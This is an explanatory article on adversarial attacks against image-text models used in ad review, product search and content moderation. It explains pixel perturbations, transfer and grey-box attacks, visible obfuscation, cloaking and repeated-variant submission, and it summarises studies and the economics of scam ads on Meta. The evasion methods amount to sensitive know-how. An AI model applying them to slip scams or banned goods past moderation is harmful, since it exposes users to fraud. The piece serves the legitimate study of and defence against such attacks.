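# Adversarial attacks on image-text models in advertising and content moderation

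## How image-text models judge ads, products and posts

Image-text models are machine-learning systems that process pictures and words together. Some convert an image and a text into lists of numbers and compare the lists. Others, called vision-language models (VLMs), take an image and a question as input and write an answer. Online platforms use these models to decide which advertisements may run, which products a shopper sees first and which posts to take down. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an image or its text that makes the model misjudge it, while people still see roughly the same thing or at least understand the message.

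Platforms use software for this work because there are too many images for people to review. Google, for example, has to sort billions of ads by its content policies, according to *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Qiao and colleagues, 2024). Content that misleads the software may therefore never reach a human reviewer.

### An ad from upload to display

When a shop uploads an ad for e-cigarettes, which Meta's advertising rules forbid, review starts automatically. The ad includes the image or video that viewers will see (the ad creative), some text, a choice of audience and a link to a landing page, the web page that opens when somebody clicks. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review that relies mainly on automated tools and usually finishes within 24 hours, before the ad runs. It may cover the landing page and the targeting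 as well as the creative. Google also reviews search keywords, and its *About the ad review process* gives one business day as the usual time. The landing page has to be complete before Google can review the ad. By the end of 2025, Google reviewed most Responsive Search Ads, a text format, instantly, according to its *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

Google's AI removes an ad if the violation is clear. If the decision needs context, the AI flags the ad for trained operators and analysts, whose decisions later become training data for the models, according to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*. A reviewer's mistake can therefore carry over into later automated decisions. Google also considers the advertiser's past violations and reports from users.

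On Google, an ad that fails review is marked "Disapproved" and cannot show anywhere. An ad that passes is marked "Eligible", but even an e-cigarette ad that slips past review must still compete for space in an auction. According to Google's *The ad auction*, for every search the system drops disapproved ads, removes those below a minimum quality, and ranks the rest by a score that combines the bid, the quality of the ad and its landing page, the context of the search and a few other factors.

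Platforms can also review an ad again after approving it. People who see the ad can report it, and Meta may recheck an ad while it is live. Google may re-review an approved ad when its systems flag the ad, its destination or the account, and according to Google's *List of ad policies*, the ad does not run during that review. An ad that evades the first review may therefore be caught later, but it can reach viewers until then.

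The image-text model is used in the automated review of an ad's creative. It can decide a case alone or select ads for closer review. Google's published design does both, according to *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024). Sometimes the evidence lies in the combination of picture, words and link. Meta (2026) gives the example of a website that posed as a popular sporting goods shop. The site used the shop's real logo, which pointed to a fake only in combination with unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

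### Products in search and posts in a feed

Sellers need shoppers to find their products as well as permission to sell them. In product search, an image-text model helps rank listings rather than approve or reject them. The seller uploads a photo, a title and a description. The search engine can use the model to compute a list of numbers for each listing in advance, do the same for a shopper's query such as "red running shoes", and sort the listings by how closely their numbers match the query's, usually alongside price, sales and reviews.

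For a user's post, which involves no auction, the platform decides whether it stays up. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, AI finds and removes much of the violating content on its platforms, often before anyone sees it, and human reviewers handle the cases that the AI misses or cannot settle. Posts that users report don't always reach a human reviewer, because Meta lets its software resolve a report automatically when the software can analyse the post.

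People are doing less of this work. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that language models had taken over half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people. Meta wants AI to handle nine in ten of these requests for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Social Media Today interprets the plan as covering ads as well as posts. People still take part in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against losing an account. The new models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

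### From picture to verdict

An image-text model represents each image or text as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses many captioned images and adjusts the model until each image's embedding is closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Images and texts with similar meanings therefore end up with embeddings near each other. CLIP, a family of publicly available models, works this way and appears in much of the research on attacks.

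The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Real embeddings hold hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to see the arithmetic. Let the phrase "a person using an e-cigarette" have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), a photo of somebody vaping (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a photo of a bicycle (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. The phrase and the vaping photo score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the phrase and the bicycle score 0.36.

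A model that scores the similarity between images and text needs little more to work as a classifier. A policy team can write descriptions of what it forbids, and the system flags any image whose similarity to one of them is above a threshold, say 0.7. The team doesn't have to collect thousands of labelled photos first. The system can also compare new images with earlier ones. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) treat two ad images as similar when the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, and use this to find images similar to known violations. Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also apply retrieval by embedding to moderation in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*.

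A platform using a VLM asks it for a verdict. Qiao and colleagues give the sample question "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?", and their software turns the reply into a yes or a no. The longer prompt in *VModA* (2025) contains a rule, the words that appear in the image, three descriptions of what the image shows and means, and instructions to write a summary and then answer yes or no on compliance. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has a prompt for posts on the social network Bluesky that lists and defines the labels, from pornography to rudeness, and then gives the network's community guidelines as the reason for them. A platform can then change its policy by changing little more than the prompt's wording. In *BLM-Guard* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained a model to write out a chain of reasoning about a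 short-video ad along with its label, because the deception may be in the picture, the speech or the subtitles.

A model that answers in words still chooses its answer by comparing numerical scores. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* explains this with PaliGemma 2, an openly available VLM. One part of the model converts the image into tokens, the small units in which a language model handles text. The model joins these to the tokens of the question and computes a score for every token that could come next. In the simplest setting, it outputs the token with the highest score. If "no" scores slightly higher than "yes", the model answers no. To flip that answer, an attacker has to make "yes" score higher than "no", much as they would have to move a single score across a threshold.

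### False positives and false negatives

In moderation, a false positive is an acceptable item that the system flags as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that the system lets through. Moving the flagging threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce many false positives. If 1% of a million ads break the rules, a classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ads will catch 9,500 bad ads and miss 500. It will also flag 9,900 acceptable ads, which is more than half of all the ads it flags.

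To avoid blocking honest advertisers, a platform will want a high degree of certainty before it blocks anything. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, cites internal company documents showing that Meta's systems blocked an ad only when they rated it 95% certain to be fraudulent. With a threshold that high, an attacker can get a scam through by slightly lowering that rating, without making the ad look innocent.

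Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often make the opposite error, taking down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people did and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be right, since average results can improve while results for some languages or kinds of post get worse.

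Errors of either sort happen without any attacker. An attack is an attempt to produce one on demand.

### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it, even though it looks nearly the same to people. The 2014 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* introduced the idea to image recognition. According to NVIDIA, its illustrations show pictures that a model classified correctly and altered copies that look the same to people but that the model classified as ostriches.

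Researchers set a perturbation budget in advance, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, written as a fraction of the brightness range. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. In symbols, the attacker replaces the image x with x + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds the budget in size. Some studies instead cap the number of altered pixels or the overall size of the change. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the variants.

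Why should a 3% change matter? Take the simplest possible model, which multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 inputs. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the weights have an average absolute value of 0.001. Moving one input by 8/255 then changes the score by about 0.00003, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can move every input in whichever direction helps, and the small contributions all add up:

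(8/255) × 150,528 × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

If the score is the log-odds of a violation, as is common, zero means even odds. A score of 2.5 corresponds to an estimated 92% chance of a violation, and lowering it by 4.7 reduces that estimate to about 10%. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its changes push the score in random directions and mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.001, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less than 4.7.

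Real image-text models are not linear, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. The sum above illustrates the idea, but only testing can show how far an actual model's output will move. NVIDIA tested PaliGemma 2 with a photo of a red traffic light, keeping the question fixed as "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop" for the unaltered photo. NVIDIA then adjusted the pixels over twenty rounds. After four rounds "stop" still led "go" by 1.3 points, but by the twentieth "go" led by 8.1. The same method could also push the model towards "eject", an answer that no designer of a traffic system would have planned for.

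Obfuscation is a common and relatively crude form of evasion that uses visible alterations, such as noise, overlays or coded wording, to hide a violation from a filter but not from people. The sender does not need to keep these changes within a perturbation budget, because viewers may notice them as long as they still understand the offer. Text placed inside an image can also make a model judge the image by those words. This is called a typographic attack.

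Cloaking does not depend on the model's accuracy, because the advertiser shows reviewers a different page or ad from the one users see. Meta's *Circumventing systems* prohibits techniques that hide an ad's content or its landing page. A related problem is ads that contain nothing forbidden but direct users elsewhere. Meta has trained a language model to look for harmless-seeming ads suspected of steering people to illegal material, according to MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026).

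### What the attacker knows

NVIDIA's experiment was a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Kapoor and colleagues point out that usually only a company's own teams have this knowledge of its models, though anyone can have it if the developer has published the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which public model a platform started from but not its policy descriptions or threshold.

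In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an altered image on a public model such as CLIP and then uses it against a different model whose internals are unknown, hoping that both have learned to respond to the same features. Whether this works depends on the pair of models, so success against one model is fairly weak evidence that the attack will work against another.

NVIDIA observes that attackers outside the laboratory rarely control every pixel that a model receives. A sticker on a road sign, for example, has to work in changing light and from changing angles. Someone who uploads an ad creative does choose every pixel, although the platform's resizing and compression may disturb a finely computed pattern. But advertisers get little feedback. Google notifies them of a status and the policy at issue, which is far less informative than a numerical score, and repeated violations on Meta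 may get the account restricted. Even so, Wallace and colleagues report that bad advertisers create many similar ads in the hope that some will get through, a form of black-box trial and error that requires no calculation about pixels.

### What the attacker wants

The most obvious goal is to get banned content approved, which is a false negative. The e-cigarette seller wants the model's violation score to fall below the threshold while viewers still recognise the product. Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal as each study defines it. If a study counts only the model's mistakes, its rate doesn't show whether the altered images would still work as ads.

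An attacker may instead want a rival's acceptable content blocked, which is a false positive. The attacker calculates the pixel changes in the same way but with the sign reversed. This attack is harder to carry out because the attacker does not normally control what the rival uploads. The altered image has to reach the rival's account, for instance as a picture that others repost.

In product search, an attacker aims to raise or lower a product's rank. A seller can try to alter a photo so that its embedding lies closer to the embeddings of shoppers' queries. There is no threshold to cross, so any gain in similarity may help. A listing that rises also pushes down the ones it passes, even if their photos are unchanged.

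## What evasion pays, according to company documents and regulators

Scam advertisers have the most obvious motive for evading review, since an approved ad can bring them victims' savings. In March 2025, US prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of one Chinese stock scam, which lured people through Facebook and Instagram ads. The case appears in Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham's Reuters investigations of Meta, which The Pulitzer Prizes republished.

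Sellers of banned or falsely described goods want to reach customers the rules would keep from them, but they don't always have to disguise their ads. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the publication Indicator repeatedly caught Meta running thousands of ads for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real women. Some advertisers openly stated in the ads what the apps do.

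Some people earn money by helping advertisers evade review. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its advertising business in China, described "ad optimization specialists" who exploit weaknesses in Meta's enforcement, and technology firms that sell tools for making fraudulent ads look innocuous. A scammer can therefore buy help with evasion without understanding the review system.

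A seller who rises in product search gets more sales without buying more ads, and sellers also gain when a competitor is absent. Google stops an ad while reviewing it again, so a false alarm can cost a shop a weekend's sales even if Google then clears the ad. Meta's documents don't include estimates of either gain, so the amounts below concern scams and banned goods.

They also leave out much of what the industry calls ad fraud, a term that often means fake clicks and fake traffic. Fraudsters run software that loads or clicks on ads, and advertisers pay for viewers who don't exist. The ads themselves may be honest. The fraudsters have to pass bots off as people, which doesn't depend on fooling an image-text model.

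### Meta's estimates of its scam revenue

Reuters published its first story on Meta's internal documents on 6 November 2025. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to the Gulf Times reprint, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. In December 2024, staff estimated that Meta showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, according to another document from late 2024. Staff also projected that 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from a wider group of ads that included scams, illegal gambling and banned goods.

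The 15 billion are showings, so an ad that a million people see counts a million times. Dividing $7 billion by a year of such showings gives about $1.30 per thousand, which is only a rough average because the two figures come from separate documents. At that price, a scammer who takes $5,000 from one victim could pay for nearly four million showings, so scams can be profitable even when almost everybody ignores them.

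Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it counted many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true share to be lower, but he gave no new figure. At a London advertising conference in early 2026, Meta manager Rima Amin said that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of 2024 revenue, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). That is $5 billion to $7 billion. In March another Meta executive called the 10% figure misleading but gave no replacement, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

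Amin's figure is close to the $7 billion that Meta's staff had attributed to higher-risk scam ads, but it can't directly replace the 10.1%, which included banned goods. The dispute seems to be mostly about the wider category. Even by Meta's own lower number, scam ads are worth billions of dollars a year to the company.

Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives a full-year total of over 159 million scam ads removed, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, objected that reports can also fall because people give up on reporting, and that a count of removals means little without the total number of ads. Both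 objections are fair. The 92% covers only the ads that Meta found and removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed. The 159 million removed ads also can't be subtracted from the 15 billion daily showings, because the second figure counts views rather than ads.

Only part of the $7 billion that Meta earns from scam ads comes from ads that deceived its software, and the size of that part is unknown. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The rest included offers of 80% off a designer brand and promotions for fake concert tickets. A classifier that applied the written policy perfectly would have approved them. Much of the fraud in the Reuters documents came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged.

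### Staying below 95%

Flagged advertisers could stay on Meta's platforms because the company banned them only if its automated systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more, Reuters reported. If the probability was lower but Meta still considered an advertiser a likely scammer, it charged that advertiser higher prices for ads.

The rule applies to advertisers, but *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads*, the OECD entry, describes it as a rule for blocking ads, which would make it look like an image classifier's threshold. Reuters doesn't explain what goes into the advertiser's score. An altered picture might lower the score a little, or not at all if the suspicion comes from payments and complaints.

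An advertiser only has to get its score below the 95% threshold to escape a ban. On the log-odds scale, a 99.9% estimate of fraud is about 6.9 and a 95% estimate is about 2.9. If an evader could lower such a score by 4.7, the shift in the earlier example of a simple model, the 99.9% estimate would fall to about 2.2, or 90%. The advertiser would escape the ban even though the estimated odds of fraud were still nine to one.

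Before each auction, Meta's systems estimate the odds that an advertiser is a fraudster, and a likely scammer has to pay more to win. These higher prices, which Meta calls "penalty bids", give suspected scammers a reason to lower their estimated odds further. For example, if an advertiser earns $12 from every thousand showings and normally pays $8 for them, a penalty that raises the price to $10 halves the profit, and at $13 the advertiser would lose money. A scammer who earns $50 per thousand can pay $13 and still profit. The penalty therefore works best against advertisers with thin margins, which may not include frauds that empty retirement accounts.

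Under the policy, Meta sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each. Stone said the company wanted to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that scam reports fell and ad revenue dropped slightly in tests after the policy was introduced.

Meta was also slow to ban advertisers it had already caught. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. Part of the reason was the cost of false positives. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million, including revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit.

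### Twenty tries at 5%

A platform that stops 95% of scam ads still lets through one in twenty. (This pass rate has nothing to do with the 95% ban rule, which is about how sure Meta must be.) An advertiser can submit many variants of the same ad, and if each has probability p of passing, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each variant of an ad has a 5% chance of approval (p), the chance that at least one of 20 variants is approved is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 60 variants it is about 95%. Another attempt makes sense if p × V is greater than c, where V is what an approved ad earns after paying for its showings and c is the cost of one attempt. If an attempt costs $1, V has to be more than $20.

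Ad variants cost almost nothing to produce. When Horwitz bought ads on Meta as a test, the company's Advantage+ tool offered him ten AI-made alternatives with new pictures and text, and suggested that he authorise all of them. This is an ordinary feature for finding the version that sells best, but someone can generate alternatives in much the same way to find one that passes review.

The 64% figure assumes that variants pass or fail independently, but twenty variants of one ad have similar embeddings, so a model that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. Suppose that each variant of one scam design in ten passes half the time, and that the model catches every variant of the other nine. The average pass rate is still 5%, but 20 variants of a single design now get an ad through only about 10% of the time. An attacker facing such a model would do better to try different designs.

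The platform can also learn from each rejection. Qiao and colleagues described how Google searches for ads that resemble known violations. If the first rejection cuts the pass rate from 5% to 1%, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls from 64% to about 22%. Attackers also learn from rejections. Bellack wrote that offenders whom a platform can't identify can "tweak their evasion settings and try again" until volume gets accounts through. If an attacker doubles the pass rate to 10% after ten failures, the chance that any of the 20 passes rises from 64% to about 79%.

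### Accounts, fees and identity checks

Account bans limit n and add to the cost, since the advertiser needs a new account after each ban. If a platform bans an account at its k-th rejection, and the advertiser uses each account until then, one account yields on average k × p / (1 − p) approved ads. The account cost per approved ad is the price of an account divided by this number.

Horwitz paid $30 or less to open each of his accounts, and the number of flags in Meta's 2024 document was eight. The table uses $30 and eight for convenience, along with an invented price of $500 for an account that requires a convincing identity. It counts every rejection as a flag.

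| Price of an account | Ban comes after | Cost per approved ad if 5% pass | Cost per approved ad if 50% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 8 rejections | $71 | $4 |
| $30 | 1 rejection | $570 | $30 |
| $500 | 8 rejections | $1,188 | $63 |
| $500 | 1 rejection | $9,500 | $500 |

An attack that raises the pass rate from 5% to 50% saves $67 per approved ad in the first row and $9,000 in the last. When accounts are cheap and bans are lenient, a scammer has little reason to make sophisticated changes to an image, because trying repeatedly works nearly as well. Stricter account rules make scams less profitable overall, but they make a good adversarial example more valuable to the scammers who remain.

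As a test in November 2025, Horwitz told three agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and each agreed to sell him access for the signup fee and a commission. His ads promised a 10% return every week, or more than 14,000% a year compounded. They began to go live within 20 minutes, without any image attack. More than 20,000 people saw them, and over three dozen sent inquiries. He replied that he was a reporter.

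The reporter had bought access to accounts belonging to large Chinese agencies, whose ads Meta treated more leniently. When Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until a person had checked it, which might take days or never happen. In an early test without such an agency, Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately. The protected account had much the same effect as an adversarial image. One reporter tested only a few accounts, so the results don't establish a general pass rate. Meta later put the program under review and deleted the partner directory where he had found two of the agencies.

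Meta's records on China involve far more money. Staff calculated that about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China in 2024 came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Other factors may have contributed, but the size of the fall and rise suggests that the amount of banned advertising depended a good deal on how hard Meta tried to stop it.

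Google suspended more than 39 million advertiser accounts in 2024, PPC Land reports, but a ban deters advertisers only to the extent that accounts are hard to replace. On Meta, advertisers could run most ads after providing just a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number, so a banned advertiser could sign up again.

Identity checks make the new account harder to get, although Propellerfish found Chinese advertisers using AI to produce fake documents. In one analysis, Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. In Meta's tests, mandatory verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports much larger declines over the past year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But it had also introduced its own AI scanner for ads and a reporting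 portal, so the declines can't all be credited to verification.

Reuters found that Meta considered verifying every advertiser but decided against paying for it. A vendor quoted at least $20 per advertiser. Meta's staff estimated that the whole programme would cost about $2 billion, and warned that blocking unverified advertisers could also reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or almost $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. Stone said the company rejected the vendor because its process took too long, and that verification is "not a silver bullet".

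Meta has since expanded its checks on advertisers. In March 2026, it said that verified advertisers brought in 70% of its ad revenue and that it wanted 90% by the end of the year, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Because the target is a share of revenue, it doesn't show how many accounts will remain unverified, which is what matters to a scammer who opens accounts in bulk.

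### What liability does to the threshold

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced its preliminary finding that Meta was failing to protect people from scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that users in the EU had seen billions of times. The findings concern how Meta assessed and reduced this risk under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission believes Meta didn't look closely enough at tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-made or manipulated pictures of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. It also found that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically.

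The Commission wants Meta to identify who is behind the ads, for example by verifying advertisers. Its other suggestions include easier reporting for users, better training for human reviewers and an exchange of warning signals with banks. The Commission doesn't list making classifiers resistant to altered images, although "effective proactive and reactive measures to detect and act on scam ads" could cover it.

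Meta "firmly" rejected the European Commission's preliminary findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million scam-linked accounts, and that it already uses advertiser verification and AI tools against fake celebrity endorsements. Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply before any decision.

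If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's 2025 revenue was above $200 billion, so the maximum is more than $12 billion. According to the Reuters documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, while the ads with the higher legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. Staff wrote in November 2024 that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement, and that the leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. A fine near the maximum would exceed a year of revenue from the higher-risk ads, about $7 billion, but the Commission could impose a smaller one.

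A simple calculation shows how such costs bear on the threshold. Let q be the estimated probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, G the platform's loss from banning an honest advertiser, and L its loss from letting a fraudster continue, after subtracting what the fraudster pays for ads. Banning is the cheaper choice when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × G, or in other words when

q > G / (G + L).

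A 95% threshold for banning advertisers fits a platform for which a mistaken ban costs 19 times as much as a tolerated fraudster. If fines or compensation make a tolerated fraudster five times as costly, the best threshold drops to about 79%, and if the two errors cost the same, it drops to 50%. Meta hasn't said that it chose 95% this way, but any platform that weighs the two errors by cost has reason to ban on weaker evidence when its liability rises. Evaders then have to look more innocent, and more honest advertisers will lose their accounts.

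Taiwan's regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. At the rough global average of $1.30 per thousand showings, an ad would need about 140 million showings to earn Meta that much, or about six for every person on the island. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline. A platform can avoid such fines by checking advertisers' identities, without making its image-text models any harder to fool.

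Liability in one country also moves some of the harm elsewhere. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers from reaching people in Taiwan, its system showed their ads more often in the other countries they had chosen. Staff noted that the revenue moved with the ads and that "this would go for harm as well". Staff also estimated that making Meta liable for users' scam losses across Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

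The position is less settled in the United States. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes on Facebook because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims. In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, following Santa Clara County in California. The state alleges that Meta helped create and target the ads as well as carrying them, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. The Record reports that two senators have proposed a bill called the SCAM Act. Under it, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could act against social media platforms that don't make a reasonable effort to check who their advertisers are.

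## Laboratory attacks on moderation and ad classifiers

One early study of attacks on ad classifiers looked at ad blockers, which websites and ad networks wanted to evade so that people would see their ads. Ad blockers mostly relied on shared lists of web addresses and page code, which websites kept evading by changing their code. By 2018 some developers had begun to recognise ads by their appearance instead. Adblock Plus, for example, was working on Sentinel, a model that finds ads in screenshots of Facebook. In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues tested whether visual detection would end the contest between ad blockers and websites, and concluded that it would only shift the contest from code to images.

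### Attacking with only part of a page

The researchers attacked seven visual detectors. Three looked for the AdChoices logo, which many ad networks put on their ads. Three neural networks examined separate frames of a page, and the seventh detector, modelled on Sentinel, examined a screenshot of the whole page. None compared pictures with text as CLIP does, but the neural networks were vulnerable to the same kind of pixel attack.

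An attack on the whole-page detector faces a problem that most laboratory attacks avoid, because no single party controls the whole image. In NVIDIA's traffic light experiment, the attacker chose every pixel. On a web page, an ad network fills the ad's frame, the publisher controls everything around it, and neither knows exactly what the other will show. A pattern of pixel changes that hides one ad on one page may therefore fail when the page loads a different ad.

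So the researchers computed one pattern for many pages at once. If x₁ to xₙ are screenshots and L measures how confidently the detector finds ads, they searched for the single pattern δ that makes

L(x₁ + δ) + L(x₂ + δ) + … + L(xₙ + δ)

as small as possible. They used 200 screenshots of news sites for the search and 20 screenshots of other news sites for the test. When they laid the pattern over the whole page as an almost transparent film, which a publisher could do, the detector missed every ad in the test.

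Tramèr and colleagues report 100% success against all seven detectors, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 or 4/255 for the networks that examined frames. In one variant, an ad network that altered only its own ads on BBC pages evaded the whole-page detector 95% of the time.

These test sets were small. An attack that fails on 14% of pages would still succeed on 20 pages in a row about 5% of the time. The attackers also had an unusual advantage, because an ad blocker runs on its users' computers, where anyone can inspect the model. The authors call this "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". A platform that keeps its review models on its own servers gives attackers much less access to them.

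### What partial knowledge is worth

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI measured how much less effective attacks become when the attacker knows less about the model. They used the Hateful Memes dataset, in which the picture and the caption together determine whether a meme is hateful. For example, the caption "time to go home" can be harmless over a photo of an office and hateful over a photo of refugees.

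The attacks targeted six models that combine image and text. In three of them, the developers had retrained the image component along with the rest of the model. The other three used an unmodified public object detector. All six performed poorly even on unaltered memes, classifying 59% to 63% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The researchers limited image changes to 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 26/255, which is much larger than the 8/255 common in later work. Text changes included typos, emojis, split words and unusual letters. The researchers counted only memes that a model had judged correctly before the attack, and reported the share it got wrong afterward.

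| What the attacker has | Wrong after image changes | Wrong after text changes |
|---|---|---|
| No technical skill (random changes) | 5–8% | 9–15% |
| Public vision models | 12–17% | not tested |
| The public object detector that the target uses | 45% | not tested |
| The data that the target learned from | 44% | 16–19% |
| The target model itself | up to 98% | 25–30% |

An attacker with the training data can train a similar model and use it for a transfer attack. When the researchers attacked image and text together this way, one model misjudged 73% of the memes it had previously classified correctly, and another misjudged 67%. If the memes that the models had already misjudged stayed misjudged, accuracy fell from 59% to about 16% for the first model and from 62% to about 21% for the second.

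Changing the picture did more damage than changing the text, even though the models relied heavily on the text, probably because a picture gives the attacker more room. If an attacker may change 7% of the characters, the limit for light edits, a 60-character caption allows about four changes, and people must still be able to read it. In a picture, the attacker can shift every pixel value slightly in the most harmful direction. Even if a model relies mostly on text for ordinary memes, the image can outweigh the text when an attacker pushes the image features to values that ordinary pictures never produce.

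Full access didn't always help. Against the three models with the public object detector, an attacker with full access caused errors in only 24% of cases, compared with 45% for an attacker who had only the detector. The detector contains a step that blocks the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the result, so the researchers had to work around it. They treat the 24% as a lower bound, since the low rate may reflect a poor attack rather than robust models.

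The attack that used only the detector was more direct. The researchers paired a hateful meme with a harmless one that had the same caption, then altered the hateful meme's picture until the detector's output for it was close to its output for the harmless one. They could do this for the 483 memes that had such a counterpart. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that public components are a weak point, since a platform that uses one unchanged gives every attacker access to part of its system.

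All these percentages combine hateful memes misclassified as harmless with harmless memes misclassified as hateful, so they don't show how much banned content would have got through.

### Alterations that anyone can see

An attacker who visibly obfuscates a picture may not need to know anything about the model. Most research on adversarial examples had left out such changes because the altered picture had to look the same as the original.

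*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), by Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, presents a public test of how well classifiers handle images altered to evade them. Its 22 alterations include grids of icons, repeated lines of text, swirls and the textures of famous paintings. According to the paper, these resemble alterations the researchers had seen attackers use against Google's image policy classifiers. Other researchers have collected obfuscated images from real platforms or tried simple alterations on commercial nudity detectors.

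The test uses ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and contains no banned content. The models have to sort the photos into 16 broad groups such as dogs, boats and clocks. For each alteration, the researchers looked for settings that fooled a strong classifier, then checked 50 altered pictures by eye. They accepted the settings only if people could still recognise at least 48 of the pictures.

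Developers may train on 19 of the alterations but not on the other three, which stand in for tricks a platform hasn't seen yet. One of the three turns the picture grey and covers it with a coloured pattern. Another reduces contrast by different amounts in triangular areas. The third places the picture at an angle inside another photo, such as on a phone screen. A model scores a point for a photo only if it recognises all three versions, because a real attacker could try all three and needs only one to work.

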